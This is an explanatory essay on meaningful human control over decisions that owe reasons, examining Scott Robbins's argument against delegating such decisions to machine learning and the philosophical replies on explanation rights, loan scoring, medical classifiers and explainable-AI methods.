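# Meaningful human control over decisions that require an explanation

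## The claim and the terms it uses

Meaningful human control is more than nominal human control over a machine's output. Philosophers, lawyers and engineers use the phrase when they ask how much of a decision people may hand to a computer. The question is most pressing when the person affected can demand reasons. An official may have to explain a shooting, the grounds for keeping someone's data, or a suspicion of fraud. If the official relied on a computer, they may be able to answer only that the system flagged the case. The person then learns where the decision came from, but not what counted against them or whether it should have.

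Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, used the three questions to introduce an interview with Scott Robbins about his doctoral thesis. Robbins, who trained in computer science and the ethics of technology, had asked how a state can use artificial intelligence (AI) against terrorism and still keep people in control of it. He defended the thesis on 22 January 2021. The Dutch government had resigned a week earlier because officials had wrongly pursued thousands of people over welfare fraud, as the broadcaster DW reported in *Dutch government resigns over child benefits scandal* (2021).

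Robbins chose counter-terrorism because its goal is plainly good, so he could concentrate on the means. The machines he has in mind include weapons that pick their own targets, border systems that compare travellers' faces with a database of suspects, and airport cameras whose software picks out people who loiter or look nervous. His central argument does not depend on terrorism, though, and he illustrates much of it with bank loans and medical diagnoses.

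Robbins (2021) claims in *Machine Learning and Counter-Terrorism* that any "decision requiring an explanation should not be made by machine learning" algorithms. A decision requires an explanation when it may harm someone or infringe a right, so that whoever makes it owes reasons for it. The explanation owed is a justifying one, which states the considerations behind the decision so that a person can judge whether they were good reasons. A technical account of how the output arose would not be enough.

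Robbins accepts automation in which people write the considerations into the program themselves, so Delta's summary, that decisions that require an explanation "must not be delegated to AI powered machines", is broader than the thesis. Robbins mostly uses "AI" there to mean machine learning, although by his own definition even a short program that escapes mazes by following the wall counts as AI.

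Keeping these decisions away from machine learning is one of four conditions he thinks are necessary for meaningful human control over AI in counter-terrorism. The state must also have collected the training data in line with liberal democratic values, be open with citizens about the tasks it gives to machines, and confine each system to an "envelope", meaning known limits on its inputs, outputs, purpose and surroundings.

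At the end of the thesis, Robbins also suggests, as a hypothesis, that the outputs in need of explanation are evaluative ones with morally significant consequences. An evaluative output contains a judgement as well as a description ("suspicious", "high-risk", "a good candidate"), while a descriptive output states a checkable fact. In the Delta interview he put the contrast in terms of testing. Anyone with the footage can check a report that someone has wandered around the same two metres for more than two minutes. Robbins holds that there is no such check for a report that the person is suspicious, so nobody can find out how well the system works. A reader could accept this objection without accepting the one about missing reasons, or the reverse.

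### Hand-coded rules and machine learning

Robbins uses the field's nickname "good old-fashioned AI" for systems built from explicit rules that people have written. For example, a bank's credit staff might agree to refuse a loan to anyone whose debt payments take more than 40 per cent of income, and a programmer would write that rule into the software. If an applicant earns 3,000 euros a month and pays 1,350 euros on existing debts, the ratio is 45 per cent and the software refuses the loan. Anyone who reads the code can see that the refusal was based on the debt ratio and that the limit was 40 per cent. The applicant can also dispute the limit by asking the staff why they chose 40 per cent and not 50.

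Readable rules can still be bad, because their designers can include only the considerations they thought of. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, describes an automated system for deciding which sick people should get a state-funded carer. The system had a field for foot problems, and an assessor entered that one person had none because that person was an amputee.

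With machine learning, the bank gathers records instead of writing the 40 per cent rule. The records might cover 50,000 past borrowers and show their incomes, debts, job changes and postcodes, and whether each repaid. A training program starts from arbitrary numerical weights, uses them to estimate each borrower's chance of default, compares the estimates with what happened, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the errors. It repeats this many thousands of times. The bank then enters the new applicant's details, and the trained program calculates the chance of default, perhaps 23 per cent. If the bank has chosen to refuse everyone above 20 per cent, this applicant gets the same refusal as before. People chose the records, the outcome to predict and the cut-off, but nobody chose how heavily a job change or a postcode should count. The debt ratio may have mattered a great deal or hardly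 at all.

The result also depends on what the bank sets the program to predict. If the bank had trained it on loan officers' past decisions instead of repayments, the program would have learned to imitate the officers, including their prejudices. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats coding rules that people have already worked out, imitating past decisions, and predicting an outcome as separate forms of automation. The same chapter points out that people can apply by hand a rule drawn from data. A loan officer could do so with a printed scorecard and a pencil, so where a rule came from is a separate question from who or what applies it.

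Robbins worries most about deep learning systems, which pass the applicant's details through many layers of arithmetic, each recombining the results of the one before. A developer can print out every weight in such a system and still be unable to explain, in terms a loan officer would recognise, which considerations led to the refusal. The system is opaque, meaning that the people who use it cannot tell which considerations it uses or how much each one counts. Opacity comes in degrees, and a learned scorecard with six entries is easy to read, unlike a network with millions of weights. Robbins acknowledges that machine learning includes methods other than deep learning.

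Secrecy can leave the applicant as uninformed as opacity does. If the bank does not disclose its 40 per cent rule, the applicant has to guess the reason for the decision, but the bank's staff know it and could disclose it. Robbins regards such secrecy as a serious but separate problem. A court could order the bank to publish its rule, whereas the same order applied to an opaque system would produce only a long list of numbers.

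### Deciding, recommending and flagging

The effect of a figure of 23 per cent depends on how the bank uses it. The machine decides if the bank lets it send out the refusal letter. It recommends if it shows "refuse" to a loan officer who makes up her own mind. It flags if it proposes no outcome and only moves the file to a pile that an officer reads with more care.

Robbins's example of flagging is credit card fraud. When the software classifies a payment as fraudulent, the bank locks the card until the customer confirms the payment. Because the customer makes the final decision, Robbins sees no need for the software to give reasons. He treats a terrorism watch list differently, since a person whom the software labels a terrorist may lose the freedom to fly. But even a flag can burden people. The customer can't use the card while it is locked, and a traveller whom a face recognition system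 wrongly picks out at an airport has to sit through an interview.

A system's use can also differ from its purpose on paper. Robbins describes an intelligence analyst whose digital assistant might respond to a simple search by running an evaluation that automatically puts someone on a no-fly list. Analysts who cannot tell what material the assistant draws on lack the information they need to use their own judgement, and he thinks they then merely rubber-stamp its output. Delegation therefore means letting a machine's output settle a matter, whether or not a person formally signs it off. For example, a loan officer who approves every recommendation without reading it has delegated those decisions, even though she signs the letters.

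### In, on and off the loop

Writers on weapons classify similar arrangements by the person's place in the process. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report on armed robots, uses three categories. A weapon with a human in the loop can select a target and fire only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself, while an operator oversees it and can override it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires without any human input. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an argument about the US Department of Defense, still explains the terms in much the same way, and uses "off the loop" and "out of the loop" interchangeably.

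An operator who is in the loop must act for the weapon to fire, while one who is on the loop must act to stop it. Robbins illustrates the remaining case with a drone that carries face recognition software and is sent to kill Osama bin Laden. Once its operators activate it, the drone finds, follows and kills anyone it identifies as bin Laden, and they can no longer intervene. At the bank, an officer who must confirm each refusal is in the loop, and one who watches the refusals go out and can halt them is on the loop.

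Human Rights Watch already saw that these labels could mislead. It counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. The labels describe a person's place in the process, but not how much that person knows, how long they have to think, or whether anyone would let them say no.

The word "meaningful" was an attempt to deal with this. In *Killer Robots* (2013), the British campaign group Article 36 called on the UK government to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It argued that a human who only sets some parameters of a weapon's mission has too little control. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the group with making the phrase prominent and describes its spread to automated cars, medical care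 and software that supports decisions about people. Delta applied the phrase to the Dutch benefits scandal. What it requires is still in dispute.

### Three questions in one claim

Robbins's conclusion depends on the answers to three questions, and people who agree about one of them can part ways over the next.

Which decisions need reasons? A refused loan may change a family's life, while a computer's bad chess move harms nobody, and many decisions fall between the two. One could argue that for most of those in between, people are owed only a low error rate.

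Robbins holds that people are owed reasons for some decisions, such as an accusation of fraud, and objects to the hope that engineers will build software to give those reasons. These objections don't depend on how good the engineers are.

Suppose that no software can justify the accusation. One caseworker might still justify it after reading the file afresh, while another might only repeat the machine's verdict and sign it. Both are in the loop and both have signed, so an account of meaningful human control has to distinguish them by something else.

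## Which decisions require an explanation

*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) uses an exchange between a police officer and a judge to show what people want when they ask for an explanation. The officer says that a prisoner is high-risk, and the judge asks why. If the officer replies that the prisoner threatened to do much more harm once free, the judge may accept the label and pass a longer sentence. If the officer replies that the prisoner is dark-skinned and looks menacing, the judge should reject it. Both replies explain the label by giving the reasons behind it, but only the first justifies it. Either reply gives the judge enough information to accept the label or overrule it.

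### Answers that fall short

Other answers can be true and still give the judge nothing to assess. When Robbins's daughter hits her brother, Robbins wants to hear that her brother took her favourite stuffed animal, because then he can tell her whether that was a good enough reason. He does not want to hear that she raised her right arm and moved it forward at high velocity, which is a causal account of how the blow happened.

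A description of the algorithm also fails to explain a particular decision, because it applies equally to every decision the algorithm makes. In 2015 Google's photo software labelled two young black people as gorillas. Google could have said that features of the picture correlated with training pictures that carried the label, but that is true of every label the software applies. People wanted to know what in this picture had led to this label. Robbins makes the same complaint about the published account of AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go. The program simulates many continuations of the game and plays the move that the simulations visited most often, whether that move is good or bad.

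One could also justify a decision by the system's track record. Robbins objects with a case in which the best heart surgeon in the world leaves a sponge inside a patient. When a nurse asks why, someone answers that it was good to leave it there because the best surgeon in the world decided to. The answer is absurd, but partly because the nurse already knows that sponges do not belong in patients. When nobody can see directly whether an output is right, a record of success is real evidence that it is.

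*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) discusses the view of the philosophers Durán and Jongsma that doctors may trust a chemotherapy dose recommended by a system if its method is reliable. Durán and Jongsma require more than a good test score. Software that claimed to read criminality from faces would fail their standard however well it scored, because experts do not regard faces as evidence of criminality. Buijsman replies that having grounds to believe an output is different from being justified in using the system on people. If a suspect asks why the police suspect her and is told only that the software is usually right, she still does not know what its output was based on, so she cannot contest it.

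A correct decision can also have a bad explanation. Robbins gives the example of an algorithm that flags someone as a dangerous criminal because of the person's race, when the person happens to be a dangerous criminal. The flag is accurate, but the explanation doesn't justify it. He compares this with a chess player who finds the best move by chance while trying to make the board look more balanced, so nobody should rely on that player's advice about the next move.

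Seth Lazar (2022) adds in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that people are secure only when those with power reach the right decision by proper procedures. If we do not know how they decide, we have to allow for a substantial chance that they decide unreliably. He also separates explanations from mere justifications, which show that an act was permissible without showing how anyone came to do it. In the example of the criminal, the police might later compile a file of violent offences that fully supported the flag. The file would be a mere justification, and it would hide that the person was flagged because of their race.

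### Harm as the trigger

Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum have all adopted principles that Robbins reads as requiring AI to be explicable. He thinks the requirement should apply to particular decisions, not to the AI that makes them. When his daughter hits her brother, he demands an explanation because she hurt someone, but when she suddenly starts to dance and cannot say why, he lets it go because the dance hurt nobody. It would be silly to conclude from the first case that children must be explicable.

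It is wrong to make a potentially harmful decision without being able to explain it, whether or not a computer is involved. Some published principles apply only to "socially significant" decisions. Robbins replies that once someone specifies which decisions those are, the principle is no longer about AI.

Robbins's rule avoids one common objection because it covers the bank manager as well as the bank's software. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, complain that defenders of such a right demand more justification for certain automated decisions than for comparable decisions elsewhere, without good grounds. But following Robbins's rule would be demanding for everyone. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, points out that taking the demand for explanation seriously would mean scrutinising institutions far more closely than anyone ever scrutinised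 actuaries and bank managers. She does not think this refutes the demand, but she thinks its defenders need a very strong case.

The example of the two children also makes the rule look more definite than it is. The blow did cause harm, but the rule covers any decision that could cause harm, and a dancing child could knock over a lamp. Robbins concedes that it would be incredibly hard to establish that an algorithm carries no risk of harm. His rule is useful only if "capable of causing harm" excludes remote possibilities, so its scope depends heavily on which cases he exempts from explanation.

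### Three cases that Robbins permits

The mildest case is a blocked bank card, which the customer unlocks by confirming the payment. Robbins grants that false alarms are annoying, but he thinks all that matters is whether the software outperforms other methods. That is plausible for someone at home with a second card. But a customer whose only card stops working at a hotel desk abroad may lose the room, and she can't lift the block if the bank sends its query to a phone she no longer has. The case for omitting an explanation therefore depends on both how little harm the decision does and how quickly the customer can reverse it.

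Robbins's medical example is software that classifies a picture of a mole as malignant or not. He cites studies in which it did better than dermatologists, who themselves find it hard to describe what a malignant mole looks like. He describes the consequence of the decision as simply a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing. In *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025), his main point is that there is no ethical need to know why the software flagged a mole if a biopsy can show whether it was right.

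But the biopsy, which Robbins relies on as a check, follows only if the software calls the mole malignant. If the software calls a cancer benign and the doctor accepts that, nobody takes a sample, and the patient may not find out until the cancer has spread. The software can therefore cause harm, though it may still be the better choice, because a doctor who relied on her own eyes would miss some cancers too.

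The software may also harm some groups more than others. Robbins acknowledges that it performs poorly on dark skin. He classes this as a fault in efficacy, or how well the system works, because the software does not use skin colour as a reason for or against diagnosing cancer. He compares it to a speaker who rehearses well but then rushes in front of an audience. Asking the speaker for reasons would not help, because the speaker never decided to do badly.

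Robbins seems right that test results broken down by skin colour would reveal the problem, while an explanation of one patient's result would not. But the clinic's decision to use the software on patients with dark skin could also harm them, so by his own rule the clinic has to explain that decision. It can do so without knowing how the software works, by showing how often the software and the clinic's doctors each make mistakes on dark skin.

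The third case is software that listens to emergency calls for voice patterns associated with cardiac arrest and alerts the operator. Robbins reports that it recognised cases 30 seconds faster than operators on average, with 93 per cent accuracy compared with their 73 per cent. He says it cannot cause harm because, at worst, it misses an arrest and leaves the caller no worse off than without the software.

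That holds only if operators listen as carefully as before. In a footnote, Robbins credits the philosopher Seumas Miller with the worry that they may come to assume there is no arrest unless the software reports one. Suppose both accuracy figures are shares of real arrests recognised. Out of 100 arrests, operators alone would recognise 73, and operators who relied entirely on the software would recognise 93. But some of the seven that the software misses may be among the 73 that an attentive operator would have caught, and those patients would be worse off. Buijsman describes an experiment that makes the worry credible, in which recruiters with a more accurate tool made less effort and chose worse than recruiters with a less accurate one. False alarms can also do harm, if an ambulance goes to the wrong call first.

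A strict harm rule would therefore require explanations from the mole classifier and the call detector, but few people would want to give up either tool because it couldn't provide one. Lazar offers a better reason to permit them. He accepts, for medicine, the objection that patients would rather have a mysterious treatment that works than a less effective one that doctors can explain, because trials can measure accuracy over time, patients have good reason to trust their doctors, and doctors want what their patients want.

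A refused loan fits that description poorly. The bank and the applicant want different things, and because the bank never lends the money, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. Robbins now places loan refusals among the outputs that no one can independently verify. On this view, a decision needs an explanation when it could do serious harm and no one can check or undo it in time. This rule is narrower than the 2019 rule and fits his examples better.

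### Where the threshold lies

Robbins says that anyone claiming an algorithm's decisions are harmless would first need some standard of risk. He does not propose one or say who should set it.

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) argues that people have no right to an explanation when little is at stake. When much is at stake, the requirement depends on what the institution hands out. If it imposes harms or distributes entitlements, such as punishments or welfare payments, it must not use a procedure so opaque that people cannot learn how to comply with its rules. If it distributes benefits, such as jobs, a more general explanation may be enough. She uses this distinction to make sense of United States law, under which lenders must give their principal reasons for every adverse credit decision, while employers have to justify their hiring methods only once there is evidence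 of discrimination.

The threshold also depends on the society. Vredenburgh thinks a refused credit applicant has a claim to a more personal explanation where poorer people need credit to pay for an education. The claim is weaker where lenders use many different scoring models, because any one set of criteria then matters less.

Small decisions can have a serious combined effect, however. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs in the United States for which he was qualified. Every application included a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Judged separately, each rejection might fall below any sensible threshold for requiring an explanation, but together they shut him out of that kind of work. Vredenburgh would let people like Behm report their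 rejections to a free advocate, who could spot the pattern and demand reasons.

Both philosophers imply that the bank and its software supplier can't set the standard by themselves. Vredenburgh tests a proposed right by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it, and she counts the burdens on decision-makers as well as on applicants. Lazar thinks that people subject to power should set its limits together. In practice, this suggests that the task belongs to legislatures and regulators, who would have to set the standard separately for each kind of decision.

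### Who should receive the reasons

People who agree that a refused loan requires an explanation can still disagree about who should get it. Robbins says that it should go to the person using the system, because he wants explanations for the sake of control and the user is the one who can accept, disregard, challenge or overrule the output. If software diagnoses a brain tumour and marks the parts of the scan that contributed most, a physician can judge whether the marks support the diagnosis, but the patient can do little with them. Similarly, a loan applicant who hears that her debts were too high for her income may not know whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. Robbins accepts that she should sometimes get the explanation too, for other ethical purposes such as letting her contest a mistake, but he denies that this would give anyone control over the system.

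Vredenburgh starts from the person affected by a decision. She illustrates the problem with Kafka's novel *The Trial*, in which the state arrests and executes Josef K. without ever telling him the charge. He cannot obey rules he does not know or contest a decision without knowing its grounds. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these things informed self-advocacy. She is as worried about bureaucracies as about algorithms, and argues that people need this ability wherever an institution has power over them that they cannot realistically avoid.

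People need to know the rule both to plan and to contest a decision. To contest it, they also need the main reasons for the rule, and to plan, they need some knowledge of what generally helps people satisfy it. Vredenburgh does not ask institutions to reconstruct everything that went into each decision, because she thinks that would cost too much. She answers the objection that laypeople cannot judge a debt ratio by arguing that institutions should provide free experts, much as welfare offices once gave claimants a caseworker who could tell them which form they had forgotten to sign.

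Lazar argues that those who exercise power owe explanations mainly to the political community that authorises them. He denies that a state's power would be legitimate if it always did good things but its citizens could never find out whether it used that power properly, because they could not hold it to any limits. If officials break the rules and still happen to treat someone correctly, that person may have no complaint, but everyone else does. The community needs to be able to find out how the system decides, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen can follow, but it does not need an account of every case. Where publicity would defeat the purpose of a decision, as with military targeting, officials can explain themselves to elected representatives in private.

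### One refused loan, three explanations

In the earlier example, the bank refuses an applicant with an income of 3,000 euros a month because her debt payments of 1,350 euros exceed its limit of 40 per cent of her income. If the bank's records still include a car loan of 200 euros a month that she has finished repaying, her true ratio is about 38 per cent, and she should have got the loan.

Robbins has in mind an explanation that goes to the loan officer and lists the factors that counted in this case. The officer sees a ratio of 45 per cent and no mention of the applicant's postcode. She knows the business well enough to judge that the ratio is relevant and that 45 per cent is too high, so she approves the refusal. If the software had relied on the postcode, she could have stopped the refusal. But she has no way of knowing that the applicant no longer has the car loan.

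Under Vredenburgh's proposal, the bank tells the applicant that it refuses anyone with a debt-to-income ratio above 40 per cent, because such borrowers more often fail to repay. She calculates her own ratio, gets 38 per cent, and knows that the bank has made a mistake, without needing to see how the software handled her file. If the bank's figure had been right, she could have worked out from the same rule that she needed to reduce her monthly payments by 150 euros before applying again.

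Lazar's explanation need not mention the applicant. Citizens or their representatives would learn what data the bank uses, whether it treats applicants who differ only in race alike, whether a trivial change in the data would reverse its decisions, and who is accountable for the system. They might discover that the records are often out of date, which neither the officer nor the applicant could see from one file. A state lender would owe them all of this. Lazar is less sure how much an ordinary private bank owes, since it operates with the public's permission but not on its behalf.

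The bank could meet any one of these demands without meeting the others. If only the officer gets reasons, the mistake about the car loan will probably go uncorrected, because the one person who could recognise it never hears about it. This is a problem for Robbins even on his own terms, because an officer who cannot find out that a file is wrong has limited control over the decision.

Taylor also shows that the same reason can be enough for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a mortgage because she has no long history of borrowing. She now knows what to change, but to judge whether the refusal was fair, she would have to know why the bank looks at borrowing history. A long history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or it may simply be more common among the well-off.

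Taylor doubts that an opaque system can supply this second kind of reason, or that it makes sense to ask a machine for its motives. She would judge such systems by their outcomes. If a lender's software consistently favours the rich, that is enough to act on, however the software reached its decisions. Judging by outcomes works well for patterns, but the applicant with the car loan could learn from it only that the bank is usually right. Karlan and Kugelberg concede that sometimes only an explanation would reveal that an individual decision was unjustified, but they consider such cases too rare and scattered to support a general right.

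Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, argue that the interest in self-advocacy cannot by itself support a general right to an explanation. Their reason is that in some decisions people have to discover the right criteria as they go, and explanations that are both truthful and open to checking then reduce accuracy. Where people do have a claim to a full explanation, Cordasco and Véliz derive it from legality, fairness and trust. Their objection is strongest for decisions such as hiring, where nobody can write down in advance what makes the best candidate. It is much weaker for an accusation of welfare fraud, because the law already defines fraud and the accuser only has to say which facts meet the definition.

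## The argument against delegation and the case for explainable AI

A loan officer or caseworker who owes someone reasons could perhaps get them from the machine. Researchers in explainable AI hope to make this possible with methods that state which considerations led a system to its output. Robbins argues that such methods cannot make machine learning acceptable for decisions that require an explanation, even if the engineers succeed completely. His argument runs as follows:

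1. Some decisions are wrong unless whoever makes them can give justifying reasons.
2. Machine learning does not supply such reasons, because the people who use it cannot tell which considerations it relied on.
3. An explanation added to the system helps only if a person already knows which considerations are acceptable and can check the explanation against them.
4. People who know which considerations are acceptable can write them into a program by hand.
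5. For these decisions, therefore, machine learning is impermissible without an explanation and unnecessary with one.

Robbins names the problem after Joseph Heller's novel *Catch-22*, in which insane airmen may stop flying bombing missions, but only a sane airman would ask to. He imagines a lender that spends millions on software that can explain its decisions without losing any power. The software refuses one applicant because she is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin, and the staff overturn the refusal. It accepts another because his debts are low compared with his savings and his income is high compared with his rent, and the staff approve. But staff who can tell the good reasons from the bad already know that savings and rent matter and that height does not. Robbins concludes that they could have written a program that used only the relevant factors.

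The first premise depends on where the threshold for harm lies, but few people would deny it for a refused loan or an accusation of fraud. The other premises are easier to dispute, starting with the claim that people who know the considerations can write the rules.

### Choosing considerations and setting weights

Someone can know which considerations are acceptable without knowing how much each should count. Suppose a bank's staff allow only two: the applicant's debt-to-income ratio and the number of payments she has missed. They leave out postcode, height and everything else, and let a training program find the weights in the records of past borrowers. The program arrives at this formula:

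log-odds of default = −3 + 4 × debt-to-income ratio + 1 × missed payments

The odds of default are the probability that a borrower defaults divided by the probability that she repays, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the log-odds are L, the probability of default is 1 / (1 + e^−L). An applicant with a ratio of 0.5 and one missed payment has log-odds of −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, which means a 50 per cent chance of default. An applicant with a ratio of 0.25 and no missed payments has log-odds of −3 + 1 = −2, which means a chance of about 12 per cent.

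Anyone at the bank can read the reasons from the formula. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7, the same effect as adding 25 percentage points to the debt ratio. The applicant whose file still included a paid-off car loan had a recorded debt ratio of 45 per cent. If she has missed no payments, the formula gives her a 23 per cent chance of default, so a bank that refuses everyone above 20 per cent turns her down. At her true ratio of 38 per cent, the formula would give 19 per cent and she would get the loan. She can contest this refusal as easily as one based on a hand-written limit.

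The staff knew which considerations were acceptable, but they still needed machine learning because nobody could have written the weights beforehand. With a cut-off of 20 per cent, the formula amounts to a debt limit of about 40 per cent for people who have missed no payments and about 15 per cent for people who have missed one. Experienced staff might have guessed the first limit, but it is hard to see how anyone could have reached the second just by thinking about what makes a good borrower.

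Robbins accepts that machine learning may reveal considerations that people had missed, and says that people can then hard-code them. His best reply is that they could do the same with weights. The bank can copy the three numbers into an ordinary program, so that a readable rule decides the applications and machine learning is used only to find the weights. The staff can also defend the weight on missed payments by pointing out how much more often borrowers who had missed payments defaulted than others with the same debt ratio.

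The reply works, but it changes the conclusion. Machine learning was still needed to find the rule. Copying the numbers into a fixed program doesn't make the rule understandable, because the bank could do the same with a network of millions of weights and understand it no better than before. The argument therefore supports a ban on opaque rules, whether or not a machine learned them, and permits learned rules that people can read. Robbins could readily accept this, since he objected to machine learning because it was opaque. However, the bank would have to read the weights each time they changed. If the program recalculated them every month and nobody looked at the new ones, the staff would soon be unable to say how much a missed payment counts.

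Requiring readable rules may make a system less powerful. Robbins takes it as widely acknowledged that a system gains power by giving up explainability, but Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off. Any loss probably depends on the task, since a formula can handle two figures from an application form much more easily than the pixels in a photograph of a mole.

### Recognising a bad reason

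People can also recognise a good or bad reason without being able to list all the good ones in advance. The judge in Robbins's own example can accept a prisoner's threats as grounds for calling him high-risk without having listed threats beforehand. The designers of the care assessment with a field for foot problems forgot about amputees, yet any of them would have seen at once that a missing foot matters. A person could have judged that reason if a machine had offered it, even though the hand-coded program had no place for it.

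Robbins answers part of this. Suppose a diagnostic system lists a patient's exact eye colour as one of its reasons for a diagnosis. Doctors cannot tell whether this is a good reason, but they can test whether the colour is correlated with the disease. If it is, they and ordinary programs can use that finding from then on. Until someone has run the test, the link is only a hypothesis and cannot justify this patient's diagnosis. A reviewer who rejected only the reasons she knew to be bad would accept every unfamiliar reason without a test.

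That seems right about eye colour, but people would accept the missing foot as a reason without a test. Robbins's fourth premise is therefore false wherever a machine can produce reasons that people would not have thought of but would accept on sight. This should be rare where a statute lists the permitted grounds, and common in hiring.

His third premise is also too strong, because an explanation can reveal a wrong fact to someone who has no view about which considerations are acceptable. To spot the error, the applicant with the paid-off car loan only needs to see that the bank counts her as paying 1,350 euros a month.

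All these objections depend on the explanation being true. If a system relies on the applicant's postcode but its explanation mentions her debts, even an officer who is good at recognising reasons will approve the refusal, believing it is justified.

### Counterfactuals and feature scores

There are two main ways to explain why a system refused a particular applicant.

A counterfactual explanation states a change to the input that would have changed the output. The bank could tell the applicant with a ratio of 50 per cent and one missed payment that she would have got the loan with a ratio of 15 per cent. It could also say that she would have got it with a ratio of 40 per cent and no missed payments. Both statements are true, so somebody has to choose which one to print. Anyone with access to the system can check a counterfactual by entering the changed figures, even if the system is opaque.

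But a true counterfactual can leave the reason unclear. *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of April, a job applicant whose mother bribed Yale to admit her. A hiring system advises against April and adds that it would have recommended her if her mother had not paid the bribe. The system might count the bribe as evidence of bad character, or the bribe might only cancel the credit that April would otherwise get for studying at Yale. The counterfactual fits both reasons, though a manager might accept one and reject the other.

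Feature attribution gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. One well-known method, LIME, varies the input slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model that behaves like the original system for similar inputs. The scores come from this simple model and can be very useful. If software labels a picture "wolf" and the snow in the background scores highest, its users know something is wrong. But the simple model can match the original's outputs for similar inputs without working in the same way, which is why Robbins calls the results of such methods "educated guesses".

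Scores can mislead even when nothing has to be guessed. In the loan formula example, the applicant has a ratio of 0.5 and one missed payment. Relative to someone with no debts and no missed payments, her debts add 2 to the log-odds and the missed payment adds 1, so her debts look like the main reason for the refusal. Relative to a more typical applicant, with a ratio of 0.3 and no missed payments, her debts add 0.8 and the missed payment still adds 1, so the missed payment looks like the main reason. Both sets of scores are correct, so the bank would have to say which comparison it used.

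Experiments give these methods only weak support. Buijsman reviews studies in which people saw feature scores or counterfactuals next to a system's outputs. The explanations improved people's decisions little or not at all, and didn't help them predict what the system would do with a new case. He infers that the methods had failed to make the systems understandable, so the studies provide little evidence about whether understanding would help. In a few other studies, researchers designed explanations to make the output easier to check, and participants followed wrong advice less often and performed better overall.

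### Why the person deciding needs reasons

Baum and colleagues want a more demanding kind of explanation, which they call a reason explanation. In another version of their example, a manager called Herbert has to pick three finalists for a senior job. He has read the applications himself and puts April, a Black woman, in his top three. She has good grades, relevant experience and a useful foreign language. The company's software ranks her lower without giving a reason.

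Herbert knows that an independent body has certified the software as reliable, but also that such software can have hidden biases. It may have marked April down for her race and sex. Or it may have found that people with her combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which he had not considered. He cannot tell which, so he has no good reason to follow the software or to overrule it. Its recommendation adds nothing to his decision when it matches his own judgment, and he cannot use it when it differs. Baum and colleagues concede that a track record would sometimes settle the matter, but Herbert's record may be as good as the software's, and it is hard to find out whether a company hired the best applicant.

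This matters for blame as well as the quality of the decision. People are morally responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. Herbert knows that he is rejecting April. If the software is biased and he had good grounds to trust it, he cannot know that he is discriminating against her, and Baum and colleagues conclude that he is not to blame for it. If nobody else could have foreseen the discrimination either, there is a responsibility gap, meaning a harm caused through a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

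A reason explanation would show Herbert which pieces of information counted for April, which counted against her, which weakened or cancelled others, and how strong each was. It would include whatever the system relied on, even if that was false or irrelevant, just as a person's reason for eating spinach might be a mistaken belief about its iron content. Herbert could then find out whether his assessment differs from the software's on the facts or on what the facts show.

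The example also counts against Robbins's catch. The likelihood that April will soon leave is useful to Herbert because it was not on his list. Robbins could fairly answer that it is still a hypothesis, but Herbert can test it by looking up how long similar people stayed, which he would not have known to do without the explanation.

It is unclear whether anyone can build such a system. Baum and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may contain nothing that corresponds to reasoning, and that if it does, people may be unable to access or understand it. They suggest building a simpler system that gives nearly the same recommendations and using its reasons instead. This has the same weakness as LIME, since the simpler system's reasons may differ from the original's.

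Buijsman makes a similar demand on different grounds. He argues that outcomes suffer when the person deciding gets no reasons, in reply to defenders of opaque systems, who often say that only outcomes matter. In one experiment, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Without help they were right 55.5 per cent of the time. Other participants made a first judgement, saw the verdict of a system that was right 86 per cent of the time, and could then change their minds. Their final answers were right only 53.9 per cent of the time, because they stuck with their own answer in 72 per cent of disagreements with the system. The experiment shows that people can ignore good advice, but it does not by itself show that reasons would have changed their minds, and Buijsman admits that the evidence for this is limited. He also accepts that the argument from outcomes would not count against an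 opaque system that led to better results in practice.

His solution is to require an explanation of the decision, not the system. He describes an insurer whose software pays the claims it scores highly and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without its help. An employee who rejects a claim can give her own reasons, and people whose claims the insurer pays have nothing to contest. Similarly, a system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suggests hypotheses and further tests, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results.

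These arrangements respect Robbins's rule, because the machine never makes the decision that requires an explanation, and they still make good use of opaque machine learning. But they work only if the employee assesses each file from scratch. If she learns that every file in her pile scored badly, she may read each one with suspicion, and the score will then influence a rejection that she explains on other grounds.

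### The charge of a double standard

Critics of explainable AI complain of a double standard, because human decision-making is opaque too. A loan officer may warm to a well-dressed applicant within seconds, approve the loan and then sincerely cite the debt ratio. A judge may settle on an outcome before looking for a precedent, and appeal courts rarely overturn a judge's impression of whether a witness was honest. Nobody asks judges to describe their brain activity, so the critics see no reason to demand the inner workings of a machine. They argue that a list of the main factors and their weights would already match what people provide. Buijsman attributes a related argument to the philosopher Alex John London, who points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work.

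The complaint is fair against anyone who wants to see all of a network's arithmetic. It does not apply to Robbins, who asks only for considerations and asks the bank manager for them as well. But it raises a problem for everyone who demands true reasons. If an explanation must name what actually led to the decision, many human decisions do not meet that requirement, and we do not usually conclude that people should be barred from making them.

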